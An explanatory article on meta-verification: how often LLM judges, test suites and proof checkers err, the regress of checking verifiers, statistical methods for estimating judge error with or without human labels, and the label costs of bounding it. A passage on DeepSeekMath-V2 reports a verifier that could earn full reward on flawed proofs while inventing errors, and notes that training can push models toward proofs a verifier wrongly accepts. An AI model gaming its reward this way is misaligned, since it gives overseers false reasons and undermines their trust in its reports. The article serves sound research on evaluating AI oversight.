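# Meta-verification: checking the verifiers, and what it costs to bound their error

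## Verifiers, their two kinds of error, and why checking them leads to a regress

A verifier is any procedure that judges a piece of work, such as an exam answer, a mathematical proof or a computer program, to be correct or incorrect. Meta-verification means checking how often a verifier's verdicts are wrong and whether its reasons for them hold up. Examiners and medical laboratories have long faced the same problem. It has become pressing in artificial intelligence because large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, produce answers, proofs and code faster than people can read them. Developers have therefore handed much of the checking to other programs, many of which are language models too.

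### Three examples of a verifier

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give verdicts. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets language models 245 problems at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams, each of which calls for a written proof. Such a proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so a judge reads it eight separate times, and it passes only if all eight readings accept it. A judge can assess an argument that nobody anticipated, but it can also accept a wrong argument that reads smoothly.

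A test suite for code, by contrast, is a collection of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give. A computer runs the program on each input and compares the result with the expected output. For a program that sorts lists, the suite might hold twenty lists and their sorted forms. The check takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it covers only those twenty lists. If none of them contains a repeated entry, a program that mishandles repeated entries passes. The suite can also fail a good program, for instance if it accepts only one order among tied entries when the specification allows any.

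The strictest common verifier is the proof checker, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Lean is one such language and checker. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model turned each argument into a Lean certificate that anyone can run. But Lean checks only the formal text, which may not match the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean code, and finds that the code often assumes stronger bounds on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper do. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different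 one from the paper's.

### What depends on the verdicts

A verifier's errors can affect scores on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, three separately sampled runs of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 vote on each final proof, and a proof passes if at least two runs approve it. The resulting score reflects GPT-5.5's mistakes as a grader as well as the skill of the model that wrote the proofs. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections without modelling the judge's errors.

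Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof-writing model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with a verifier's score as the reward. A verifier's blind spot probably does more harm here than in a benchmark, because training can push the model towards proofs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

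People also rely on verifiers when deciding whether to accept work. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 42% of the main results in the release have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some of the others may contain mistakes. Readers need another verifier for the results without a formalisation, and the obvious one, expert review, is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that the correctness of its solutions to an earlier set of research problems was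 hard to establish without such review.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can err in two directions. False acceptance is accepting an incorrect item; false rejection is rejecting a correct one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates that are standard in medical testing:

- **Sensitivity** (the true positive rate, $q_1$) is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts.
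- **Specificity** (the true negative rate, $q_0$) is the share of incorrect items that it rejects.

Neither rate is very informative on its own. A verifier that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and it will give any model a perfect score. Real judges vary widely in how much they lean toward accepting. On 888 proofs marked by experts, Kong and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%, respectively.

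Measuring either rate requires knowing which items are correct. A trusted label is a verdict that an evaluator treats as the truth, and it usually comes from a human expert. A calibration set contains items with both a trusted label and the verifier's verdict. The share of items labeled correct that the verifier accepted estimates its sensitivity, and the share of items labeled incorrect that it rejected estimates its specificity. (This use of "calibration" differs from calibrated confidence, which means that about 80% of the claims a system makes with 80% confidence turn out true.) Calling a label trusted assumes that it is correct. Lee and colleagues take human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that the humans either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol.

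### A thousand answers

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, 300 of them correctly. The base rate, the share of answers that are correct, is then 30%. A judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.7 checks every answer.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Incorrect answers | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

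The judge accepts 450 answers, so the evaluation reports 45% correct when the true figure is 30%. Only 240 of the 450, or 53%, are actually correct. In a training run, nearly half of the rewards would go to wrong answers. The rates in this example are not unusually bad. On Kong and colleagues' expert-marked proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the best judges they tried, had a sensitivity of 78.1% and a specificity of 70.6%.

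The general relation appears both in Lee and colleagues and in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With $\theta$ for the base rate, the share that the judge accepts is, on average,

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

which here gives $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. The first term counts the correct answers that get through and the second counts the incorrect ones. When most answers are wrong, even a modest rate of false acceptance has a great many chances to operate, and the score comes out too high. When most are right, false rejections dominate and the score comes out too low. For this judge the balance point is a base rate of 60%. There it would wrongly reject 120 answers, wrongly accept another 120, and report exactly the right percentage with 240 wrong verdicts underneath.

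Rearranging the formula gives $p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$. For this judge the factor in front of $\theta$ is 0.5, so a model whose true accuracy rises from 30% to 40% appears to go from 45% to 50%, half the true gain. Changing only the judge also changes the score. A judge with the rates that Kong and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 289 of the correct answers and 435 of the incorrect ones, and the same thousand answers would score 72%.

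### Error rates and single verdicts

Someone who knows both of the judge's rates can work back from 45% to 30%, using a correction for imperfect tests that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. This corrects the score but doesn't identify which 210 of the 450 accepted answers are wrong. A benchmark needs the error rate, but a journal with one proof in hand needs to know whether that proof is correct, and knowing that its judge has a specificity of 0.7 doesn't settle that. A spot check partly meets both needs, because a more trusted checker examines a randomly chosen fraction of the verdicts, which corrects the errors in that fraction and gives an estimate of the error rate in the rest.

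### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Many judges return a rationale with the verdict, such as a list of the errors in a proof. The rationale can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Suppose a proof fails because its ninth step divides by zero, but the judge rejects it for misusing a theorem in step three, where the theorem is used correctly. Scoring only the verdict would mark the judge as correct, yet an author who relied on the rationale would rewrite step three and leave the division by zero in place.

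Training on verdicts does not prevent this. Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their verifier for how close its score for a proof came to an expert's score. They point out that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing errors, so they added a second model to review the verifier's reasons.

Checking a verifier's reasons is easier with an answer key, meaning trusted information about the item that the checker can see while it judges. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.5 receives a proof, the errors that expert referees identified in it, and the errors that an automated verifier reported. For each error the referees identified, GPT-5.5 must first state the problem in one sentence, such as the missing hypothesis or the exact claim that is false, and then decide whether the verifier found the same error.

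Kong and colleagues measured the gap by requiring the judges' rationales, as well as their verdicts, to agree with the experts'. Under this requirement, the judges' average specificity fell by 12.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 70.6% to 55.8%, so about a fifth of its correct rejections came with reasons that did not match the experts'. Sensitivity hardly changed, presumably because a judge that rightly finds nothing wrong has little to explain.

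### The regress

A meta-verifier is a verifier that checks the verdicts or reasons of another verifier. When it is a language model, it is usually called a meta-judge or judge of judges. In their survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) define a meta-judge as evaluating the scores, rationales or critiques that human or machine judges have produced about a model's output, rather than the output itself. It receives the original question, the answers and the judge's evaluation, and its task is to validate, correct or criticise that evaluation. Shao and colleagues use "meta-verification" more narrowly, for checking whether the errors a verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score.

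A meta-verifier is also a verifier, with its own sensitivity and specificity. If a second judge with the same two rates reviews the 450 accepted answers, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it passes 192 of the 240 correct answers and 63 of the 210 incorrect ones. Of the 255 answers that pass both judges, 75% are correct, up from 53%, but another 48 correct answers are lost. The 75% depends on the second judge's rates and on the independence of its errors, which are unknown until something checks them. If the second judge instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 450 answers, the share of correct ones stays at 53%, and the two judges agree perfectly. Shared errors are a practical concern, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that enlarging a jury of identical models barely raised its accuracy.

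Using one verifier to check another leads to a regress. The second verifier's error rate is unknown until a third checks it, and the third has the same problem. Adding more levels of checking does not by itself establish the error rate of any verifier.

In practice, people end the chain of checks at some level and trust the result there. The chain in Kong and colleagues' work has three levels above the proofs: judges assess the proofs, a model called gpt-oss-120b assesses the judges' verdicts and reasons, and human experts check gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with them 96.7% of the time. When the same model judged proofs unaided, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Its reliability as meta-verifier came from annotations that experts had to write first for every proof, so that its task was mostly to compare the judges' answers with those annotations.

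Silva and colleagues conclude in their survey that stacking layers of language models has limited value without people, because the models share biases and a meta-judge mostly tests whether an evaluation is internally consistent, not whether it is true. This conclusion is their judgment, not a measured result, and it leaves open how much human checking a chain needs and at which level.

Different kinds of evidence about verifiers show different things. Mathematical theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many trusted labels guarantee a given bound on error, but not whether a particular judge satisfies those assumptions. If a sound checker accepts a formal proof, the formal statement follows from its axioms, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what its author intended. Controlled experiments that add or remove a meta-verifier and hold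 the rest fixed can show that it reduces errors on the tasks and models tested. Only comparison with expert labels measures sensitivity and specificity, and these measurements are only as good as the experts and apply only to items like the ones they labeled. Audits of verifiers already in use find failures that experimenters didn't think to look for, but when auditors seek out suspicious cases, their findings don't give an error rate for ordinary ones.

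## What theory says can be learned without human labels

### Why verdicts alone cannot give an error rate

If nobody has marked the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, we know only which 450 the judge accepted. The judge may have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, with 300 of the answers correct. It may also be flawless, so that the 450 accepted answers are the correct ones, or wrong every time, so that the 550 rejected answers are the correct ones. The verdict on every answer is the same in all three cases.

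Any formula or program that estimates the judge's specificity from verdicts alone receives the same input whether the judge is flawless or always wrong, so it returns the same estimate. The true specificity is 1 if the judge is flawless and 0 if it is always wrong, so the estimate must be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Collecting a million verdicts instead of a thousand doesn't change this.

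Adding judges doesn't show which verdicts are right either. Whatever verdicts a panel gives, any one member could be right on every item, and the others would then be wrong wherever they disagreed with it. Adding a meta-verifier leaves the same problem, because ruling that a verdict is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict on the item. Disagreement does set a minimum on the judges' combined error. If two judges disagree on 20% of the items, one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. But the verdicts don't show which judge is wrong, and two judges that never disagree could both be right on every item or both be wrong on every item.

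Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a version of this for the base rate. Let $p$ be the observed frequency of some pattern of verdicts, such as "A accepts, B rejects". Suppose that each pattern is exactly as common among correct items as among incorrect ones. For any base rate $\theta$ the frequency is then

$$\theta\, p + (1-\theta)\, p = p,$$

so the data fit every base rate from 0 to 100%. Assuming that correct items attract at least as many acceptances as incorrect ones doesn't help, since "at least as many" allows equality. The result also limits honest confidence intervals. If a method always returns an interval, and that interval contains the true base rate at least 95% of the time whatever the truth may be, then it must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

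### Wang's theorem about confidence

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) applies the two-worlds argument to calibrated confidence. When a model states a confidence with each answer, its expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are right. According to Wang's theorem, any estimate of this error that uses no true labels can be off by at least one half in the worst case, however many answers it draws on. A corollary extends this to a language model that judges another model's answers, regardless of the judge's ability. The proof compares a perfectly calibrated model with one whose gap is the same large constant at every confidence level, and the two can have identical questions, answers and confidences.

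The constant of one half needs a small correction. Wang's badly calibrated model has an accuracy 100 percentage points above its confidence, which is impossible unless its confidence is zero. A feasible example gives a bound of 0.45, which is nearly the same. A model that states 90% confidence on everything may be right 90% of the time or never, so its calibration error may be 0 or 0.9. A label-free estimate must be off by at least 0.45 in one of these cases.

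The abstract of *The Verification Tax*, a preprint by a single independent author, claims that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information" about calibration, which is stronger than what the theorem shows. The theorem is about the worst case, in which the correct answers can vary while the questions and the given answers stay the same. But a question like 17 × 23 has a fixed correct answer, so a judge that multiplies correctly can tell which given answers are wrong. The theorem applies fully only if we can't assume that the judge multiplies correctly, and a meta-verifier is supposed to find out whether it does.

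Wang's measurements show that unlabeled signals are often informative in practice. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, three models' confidence correlated with their accuracy at between 0.55 and 0.95. Most correlations between confidence and the size of the calibration gap were not significant, which Wang takes as support for the theorem. However, some of these tests used very little data. One correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give.

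### Two judges and two groups of items

Estimating error rates without labels requires an assumption about the judges. The usual one is conditional independence, which means that among correct items, one judge's verdict gives no information about another's, and the same holds among incorrect items. The judges may still agree often, but only because their verdicts all depend on the truth.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observable quantities shows how much can be learned without labels. The unknowns are the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. With one judge, there are three unknowns and one observable number, the judge's acceptance rate. With two judges, there are five unknowns and three observable numbers: how often each accepts and how often both do. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven independent observable numbers, because the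 frequencies of the eight possible verdict patterns must add up to 1.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to manage with two tests, by applying both to two populations with different base rates. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work the design out for two annotators and two groups of examples. The four error rates and two base rates make six unknowns, and each group supplies three numbers. Suppose two judges mark a group of easier questions and a group of harder ones:

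| | A accepts | B accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 70% | 78% | 59.4% |
| Harder questions | 45% | 48% | 27.9% |

A judge's acceptance rate rises linearly with the base rate, with slope $J$ = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A's acceptance rate differs by 25 points between the groups and B's by 30, so their values of $J$ are in the ratio 5 to 6. The "both accept" column then determines the actual values. Solving all six equations gives base rates of 80% and 30%, a sensitivity of 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, and a specificity of 0.7 for both.

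The solution is unique if both judges do better than chance, the base rates differ, and each group contains both correct and incorrect items. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful when one group is harder. If the specificity of both judges falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on the harder questions, the six equations still have a solution, but it puts the base rates at 68% and 25% instead of 80% and 30%. Because there are as many unknowns as equations, no data are left to test the assumption.

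### Three or more judges

For larger panels, the standard model is one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers. Each item has a hidden true label, each observer has their own error rates, and errors are independent given the truth. A computer fits the model by alternating between two steps. It starts from a guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and estimates every judge's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability that each item is correct, giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. (They can settle on a solution that is not the best one.)

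With three judges there is a shortcut that shows where the information comes from. Write $v = +1$ for an acceptance and $v = -1$ for a rejection, and code the truth $y$ in the same way. Suppose that half the items are correct. A judge's average verdict is $2q_1 - 1$ on correct items and $1 - 2q_0$ on incorrect ones, where $q_1$ is its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. Both cases fit into one formula:

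$$E[v \mid y] = (q_1 - q_0) + J y.$$

The covariance of two judges, which is the average of the product of their verdicts minus the product of the averages, measures how far the verdicts move together. If errors are independent given the truth, the judges move together only through $y$. Since $y$ has variance 1 when half the items are correct,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_1, v_2) = J_1 J_2\,\mathrm{Var}(y) = J_1 J_2.$$

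Three judges give three such products, and combining them isolates each judge:

$$J_1^2 = \frac{(J_1J_2)(J_1J_3)}{J_2J_3} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v_1,v_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_1,v_3)}{\mathrm{Cov}(v_2,v_3)}.$$

Suppose the covariances, computed without any correct answers, are 0.30 for judges 1 and 2, 0.24 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.20 for judges 2 and 3. Then $J_1^2 = 0.30 \times 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36$, so $J_1 = 0.6$, and similarly $J_2 = 0.5$ and $J_3 = 0.4$. The acceptance rate, which also requires no correct answers, then separates sensitivity from specificity. If judge 1 accepts 55% of the items, its sensitivity exceeds its specificity by 0.1, and since the two add up to 1.6, they are 0.85 and 0.75.

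Values of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 would produce the same covariances, so determining the signs requires assuming that most of the judges do better than chance. The base rate of one half only simplifies the calculation. At any other base rate $\theta$, every covariance shrinks by the factor $4\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.84 at a base rate of 30%, and the covariance of all three verdicts together supplies the extra equation needed to find $\theta$.

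### When judges share errors

Conditional independence matters much more. If judges 1 and 2 share some errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text, their covariance might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 while the other two covariances stay the same.

| | True $J$ | Estimated $J$ with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Judge 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Judge 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The estimates now overstate the accuracy of the two judges that copy each other's mistakes and understate the accuracy of the independent one. Weighting the judges by these estimates would give extra weight to the shared mistakes.

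A fourth judge allows a partial check of independence. If all four judges are independent, $\mathrm{Cov}(v_1,v_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_3,v_4)$ must equal $\mathrm{Cov}(v_1,v_3)\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_2,v_4)$, because both are the product of all four values of $J$. If the fourth judge is independent of the rest and has $J_4 = 0.5$, the products are 0.08 and 0.06, so some judges must share errors.

Judges can pass the check even if their verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. Suppose three judges respond only to how polished a proof is, where half the proofs are polished and polish is unrelated to correctness. If they respond with strengths 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and otherwise err independently, the covariances are again 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. The equations return 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 as the estimates of $J$, although every judge's true $J$ is zero. A fourth judge of the same kind would pass the check too.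 The method finds whatever hidden property best explains the agreement, and outside knowledge is needed to establish that this property is correctness.

### Systems that weight verifiers by their agreement

Several recent systems use these models to choose among answers. A language model answers the same question many times, a set of verifiers scores every answer, and the system gives more weight to the more reliable verifiers and returns the answer that scores best.

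In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called Weaver, from 33 openly available judges and reward models (models trained to score answers numerically). Weaver converts all scores into accept or reject, drops the weakest verifiers, and assumes that the rest are conditionally independent. It then searches for the error rates that best reproduce how often each pair of verifiers agrees. It still needs a few labels, because it takes the base rate from a labeled 1% of the questions, typically five to ten.

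Given 100 answers per question from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct one for 87.7% of questions on average across four benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for taking the most common one. Its result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is in doubt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list 72.1%, but Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, got 64.1% when they reran Weaver's public code. They also report that the code revealed several typos in Weaver's tables. The lower figure would reduce Weaver's average to about 85.7%, still far above the simpler methods but below the 86.7% of OpenAI's o3-mini, which Weaver narrowly beats in its own table.

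FUSE uses no labels. It builds on a 2015 method by Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger that extends the three-judge calculation to larger panels. That method assumes that more than half the verifiers beat chance and that any three are conditionally independent. Lee, Ma and colleagues found substantial correlations between Weaver's verifiers even after accounting for whether an answer was correct. The 2015 method, used as published, chose worse answers than a plain average of the scores in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE therefore adjusts the score at which each verifier counts as accepting an answer. It searches for the cut-offs that make the verdicts appear least dependent, as measured by a test similar to the four-judge check. It then estimates the verifiers' error rates, uses them to guess which answers are correct, and fits its final weights to those guesses.

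On GPQA Diamond with the 70B model, FUSE chose a correct answer for 64.4% of the questions, against 57.6% for the plain average. The gain was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. FUSE reached 54.3% there and the plain average 51.4%, while a single answer was right 52.1% of the time. These figures exclude questions for which no sampled answer was correct.

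*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of the Dawid–Skene model to weight nine small language models that answer questions instead of judging answers. It gives each language model a single reliability and assumes that one that errs is equally likely to pick any of the other candidate answers. With reliabilities estimated from agreement, the weighted vote answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, compared with 76.2% with reliabilities measured on labeled questions and 71.4% with equal weights. The difference between the first two results is within statistical error, so the labels brought no detectable benefit on this benchmark.

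Choosing good answers is easier than estimating error rates, though. A system can rank answers well even when its estimates are badly wrong, as long as it generally gives better verifiers larger weights. Rozza and colleagues report a jury whose average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, implying an error rate of about 1%, but 23.1% of those answers were wrong. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The method also counted eight samples from each model as separate pieces of evidence, which probably made the overconfidence worse.

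### Bounds without independence

If independence is in doubt, one can drop it and settle for a range. Chen and colleagues assume only that someone has established minimum values for a verifier's accuracy from outside evidence. If its sensitivity is at least $a$, its specificity is at least $b$, and it accepts a share $w$ of the items, then the base rate satisfies

$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{w}{a},$$

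cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. The upper limit holds because the verifier accepts at least a share $a$ of the correct items, so the correct items cannot make up more than $w/a$ of the total. The lower limit follows in the same way from the incorrect items. For a judge that accepts 45% of answers, with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.7, the base rate lies between 21% and 56%. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range follows from this information.

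The range is wide, but a second judge can narrow it without any assumption about how the two judges' errors are related. Suppose another judge has the same guaranteed minimums and accepts only 20% of the same answers. The base rate can then be at most 25%. Both judges' ranges must contain the true base rate, so it lies between 21% and 25%.

Agreement among judges is also useful once someone has measured how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. If a panel unanimously accepts 25% of the answers, and outside evidence shows that at least 90% of unanimously accepted answers are correct, then at least 22.5% of all answers are correct. This bound holds even if the judges share errors, because the 90% already accounts for them. Keeping track of which judge gave which verdict also helps. In an application of Chen and colleagues' method to labeling toxic text with three language models, using the separate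 verdicts made the range roughly half as wide as using only vote counts.

A similar argument bounds a judge's error rate instead of the base rate. Suppose a reference verifier is wrong on at most 5% of items, and a new judge disagrees with it on 20%. On items where the reference is right, the new judge is wrong exactly when it disagrees. The new judge's error rate is therefore between 15% and 25%, regardless of how much its errors overlap with the reference's. The hard part is establishing the 5% bound, which cannot be derived from the two verifiers' verdicts alone.

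## What theory says a bound on verifier error costs in human labels

### The rule of three

A bound such as the reference verifier's 5% has to come from trusted labels. The simplest method is to draw verdicts at random, have an expert label the items, and count the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the expert finds none in $n$ verdicts. If the verifier's true error rate were $e$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-e)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that the record still leaves plausible:

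$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a verifier makes no errors on 300 labeled items, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. With 3,000 items, the bound is 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It doesn't depend on how the verifier works, so a test suite requires as many labels as a language model. But the items must be drawn at random from those the verifier will face, and the evaluator must fix the number of labels $n$ beforehand. Someone who keeps labeling until the results look good enough will claim a bound that is too low.

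If the expert does find errors, the exact binomial interval replaces the rule. For $k$ errors in $n$ labels, the lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$ of a 95% interval solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^i(1-L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

$U$ is the error rate at which $k$ errors or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance, and $L$ is the rate at which $k$ errors or more would. Three errors in 300 labels give an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, as the rule of three does:

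| Errors found | Upper bound from 300 labels | Labels needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 770 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1,700 |

A verifier's true error rate has to be well below the bound for the verifier to have much chance of meeting it. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 300 verdicts without an error.

### Why rare errors cost more

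The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect items that the verifier accepts, so only incorrect items count towards $n$. If 5% of items are incorrect, an evaluator has to label about 6,000 random items to find 300 incorrect ones. Labeling 300 random items would find only about 15, and even if the verifier rejected all 15, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 18%.

Labeling items the verifier rejected would find incorrect ones faster, but none of those could be a false acceptance. The evaluator could also make incorrect items by planting errors in correct ones. This takes little work, but the bound then covers planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the errors people and models make naturally.

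Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on accepted work can instead bound the share of accepted items that are incorrect. Checking 300 accepted items is enough to establish a 1% bound if the expert finds them all correct. This bound is much less informative about the verifier, though. If 5% of items are incorrect and the verifier accepts nearly all the correct ones, it can accept 19% of the incorrect ones and still meet the bound. In a batch where half the items are incorrect, 16% of what the same verifier accepts will be wrong.

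### Working back from a judge's score

Labels can also correct a benchmark score. The Rogan–Gladen correction takes the earlier formula for the judge's acceptance rate, $p = J\theta + (1-q_0)$, and solves it for the model's true accuracy $\theta$. Subtracting $1-q_0$, the share that the judge would accept if every answer were wrong, leaves the acceptances that depend on the model's accuracy. Dividing by $J = q_0+q_1-1$ turns them back into correct answers:

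$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the example of 1,000 answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, and it accepts 45% of the answers. If all the answers were wrong, it would still accept 30% of them. Subtracting this from the observed rate gives $0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15$. Dividing by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, gives the true accuracy of 30%.

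Small mistakes in the two rates matter, because the division by $J$ magnifies them. If a calibration set happened to put the specificity at 0.65 instead of 0.70, the corrected accuracy would be 22%. At 0.75 it would be 36%. Lee and colleagues therefore derive a variance that counts the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the score. With $n$ answers that have only a verdict, $m_1$ labeled answers that are correct and $m_0$ that are incorrect, it is

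$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only with more labels. A weak judge makes all three terms larger, since halving $J$ quadruples the variance.

Suppose the evaluator has the 1,000 verdicts and labels 200 more answers from the same model, of which 60 are correct and 140 incorrect. The formula gives a 95% interval of 30% plus or minus 13.7 points. The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge's verdicts and estimate the model's accuracy from the 200 labeled answers alone, which gives an interval of 30% plus or minus 6.4 points. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though they also provide a direct estimate of the model's accuracy.

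### Which answers to label

Some of the variance comes from a poor split between correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that for an accurate judge the best split is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

More labels should go to incorrect answers when the judge accepts few answers, since most of the model's answers are then probably wrong. The same is true when the judge errs more on incorrect answers than on correct ones. The evaluator doesn't know the error rates yet, so they start with a pilot of, say, ten correct and ten incorrect labeled answers, estimate the rates from those, and divide the remaining labels accordingly. This works only if the evaluator can influence the mix of correct and incorrect answers, for instance by drawing from a pool that experts have already marked.

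For the judge in the example, the rule splits 200 labels into 120 incorrect and 80 correct answers, which gives an interval of plus or minus 14.1 points, compared with 14.8 for an even split. Minimizing the variance formula directly gives a split of about 146 and 54, and an interval of plus or minus 13.7 points. The rule's split is less precise because the rule relies on error rates being near zero and uses the acceptance rate in place of the true accuracy. A simple random sample, which splits the labels into 140 and 60, is already close to the best split here.

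Lee and colleagues also illustrate how many labels a narrow interval takes, using a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. When the judge accepts 30% of the answers, about 200 labels bring the interval below 10 points. But the judge would also accept 30% if all the answers were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepts half the answers, the formula gives an interval about 21 points wide from 200 labels.

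### When a judge beats labels alone

With many labels and unlimited verdicts, the corrected score is more precise than the labels alone exactly when

$$\theta(1-\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0)+\theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{J^2}.$$

The left side is the variance of the true labels across answers, and the right side is the noise from estimating the judge's error rates. For the judge in the example, the two sides are 0.21 and 0.78, so the correction does not meet the condition. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, no model accuracy satisfies the condition unless both exceed about 0.854. At 0.90, the condition holds for models with an accuracy between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95, for those between 6% and 94%.

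Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against this condition using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. None satisfied it, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini did satisfy it, so whether a judge saves labels depends on the task as well as the judge.

The same trade-off shows up in rankings. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, they checked how often each method's ranking matched the one from all the votes. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never matched it, and the corrected scores did in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores matched it in 86% of the splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the noise in the estimated error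 rates outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected scores did better, matching it in 75% of the splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

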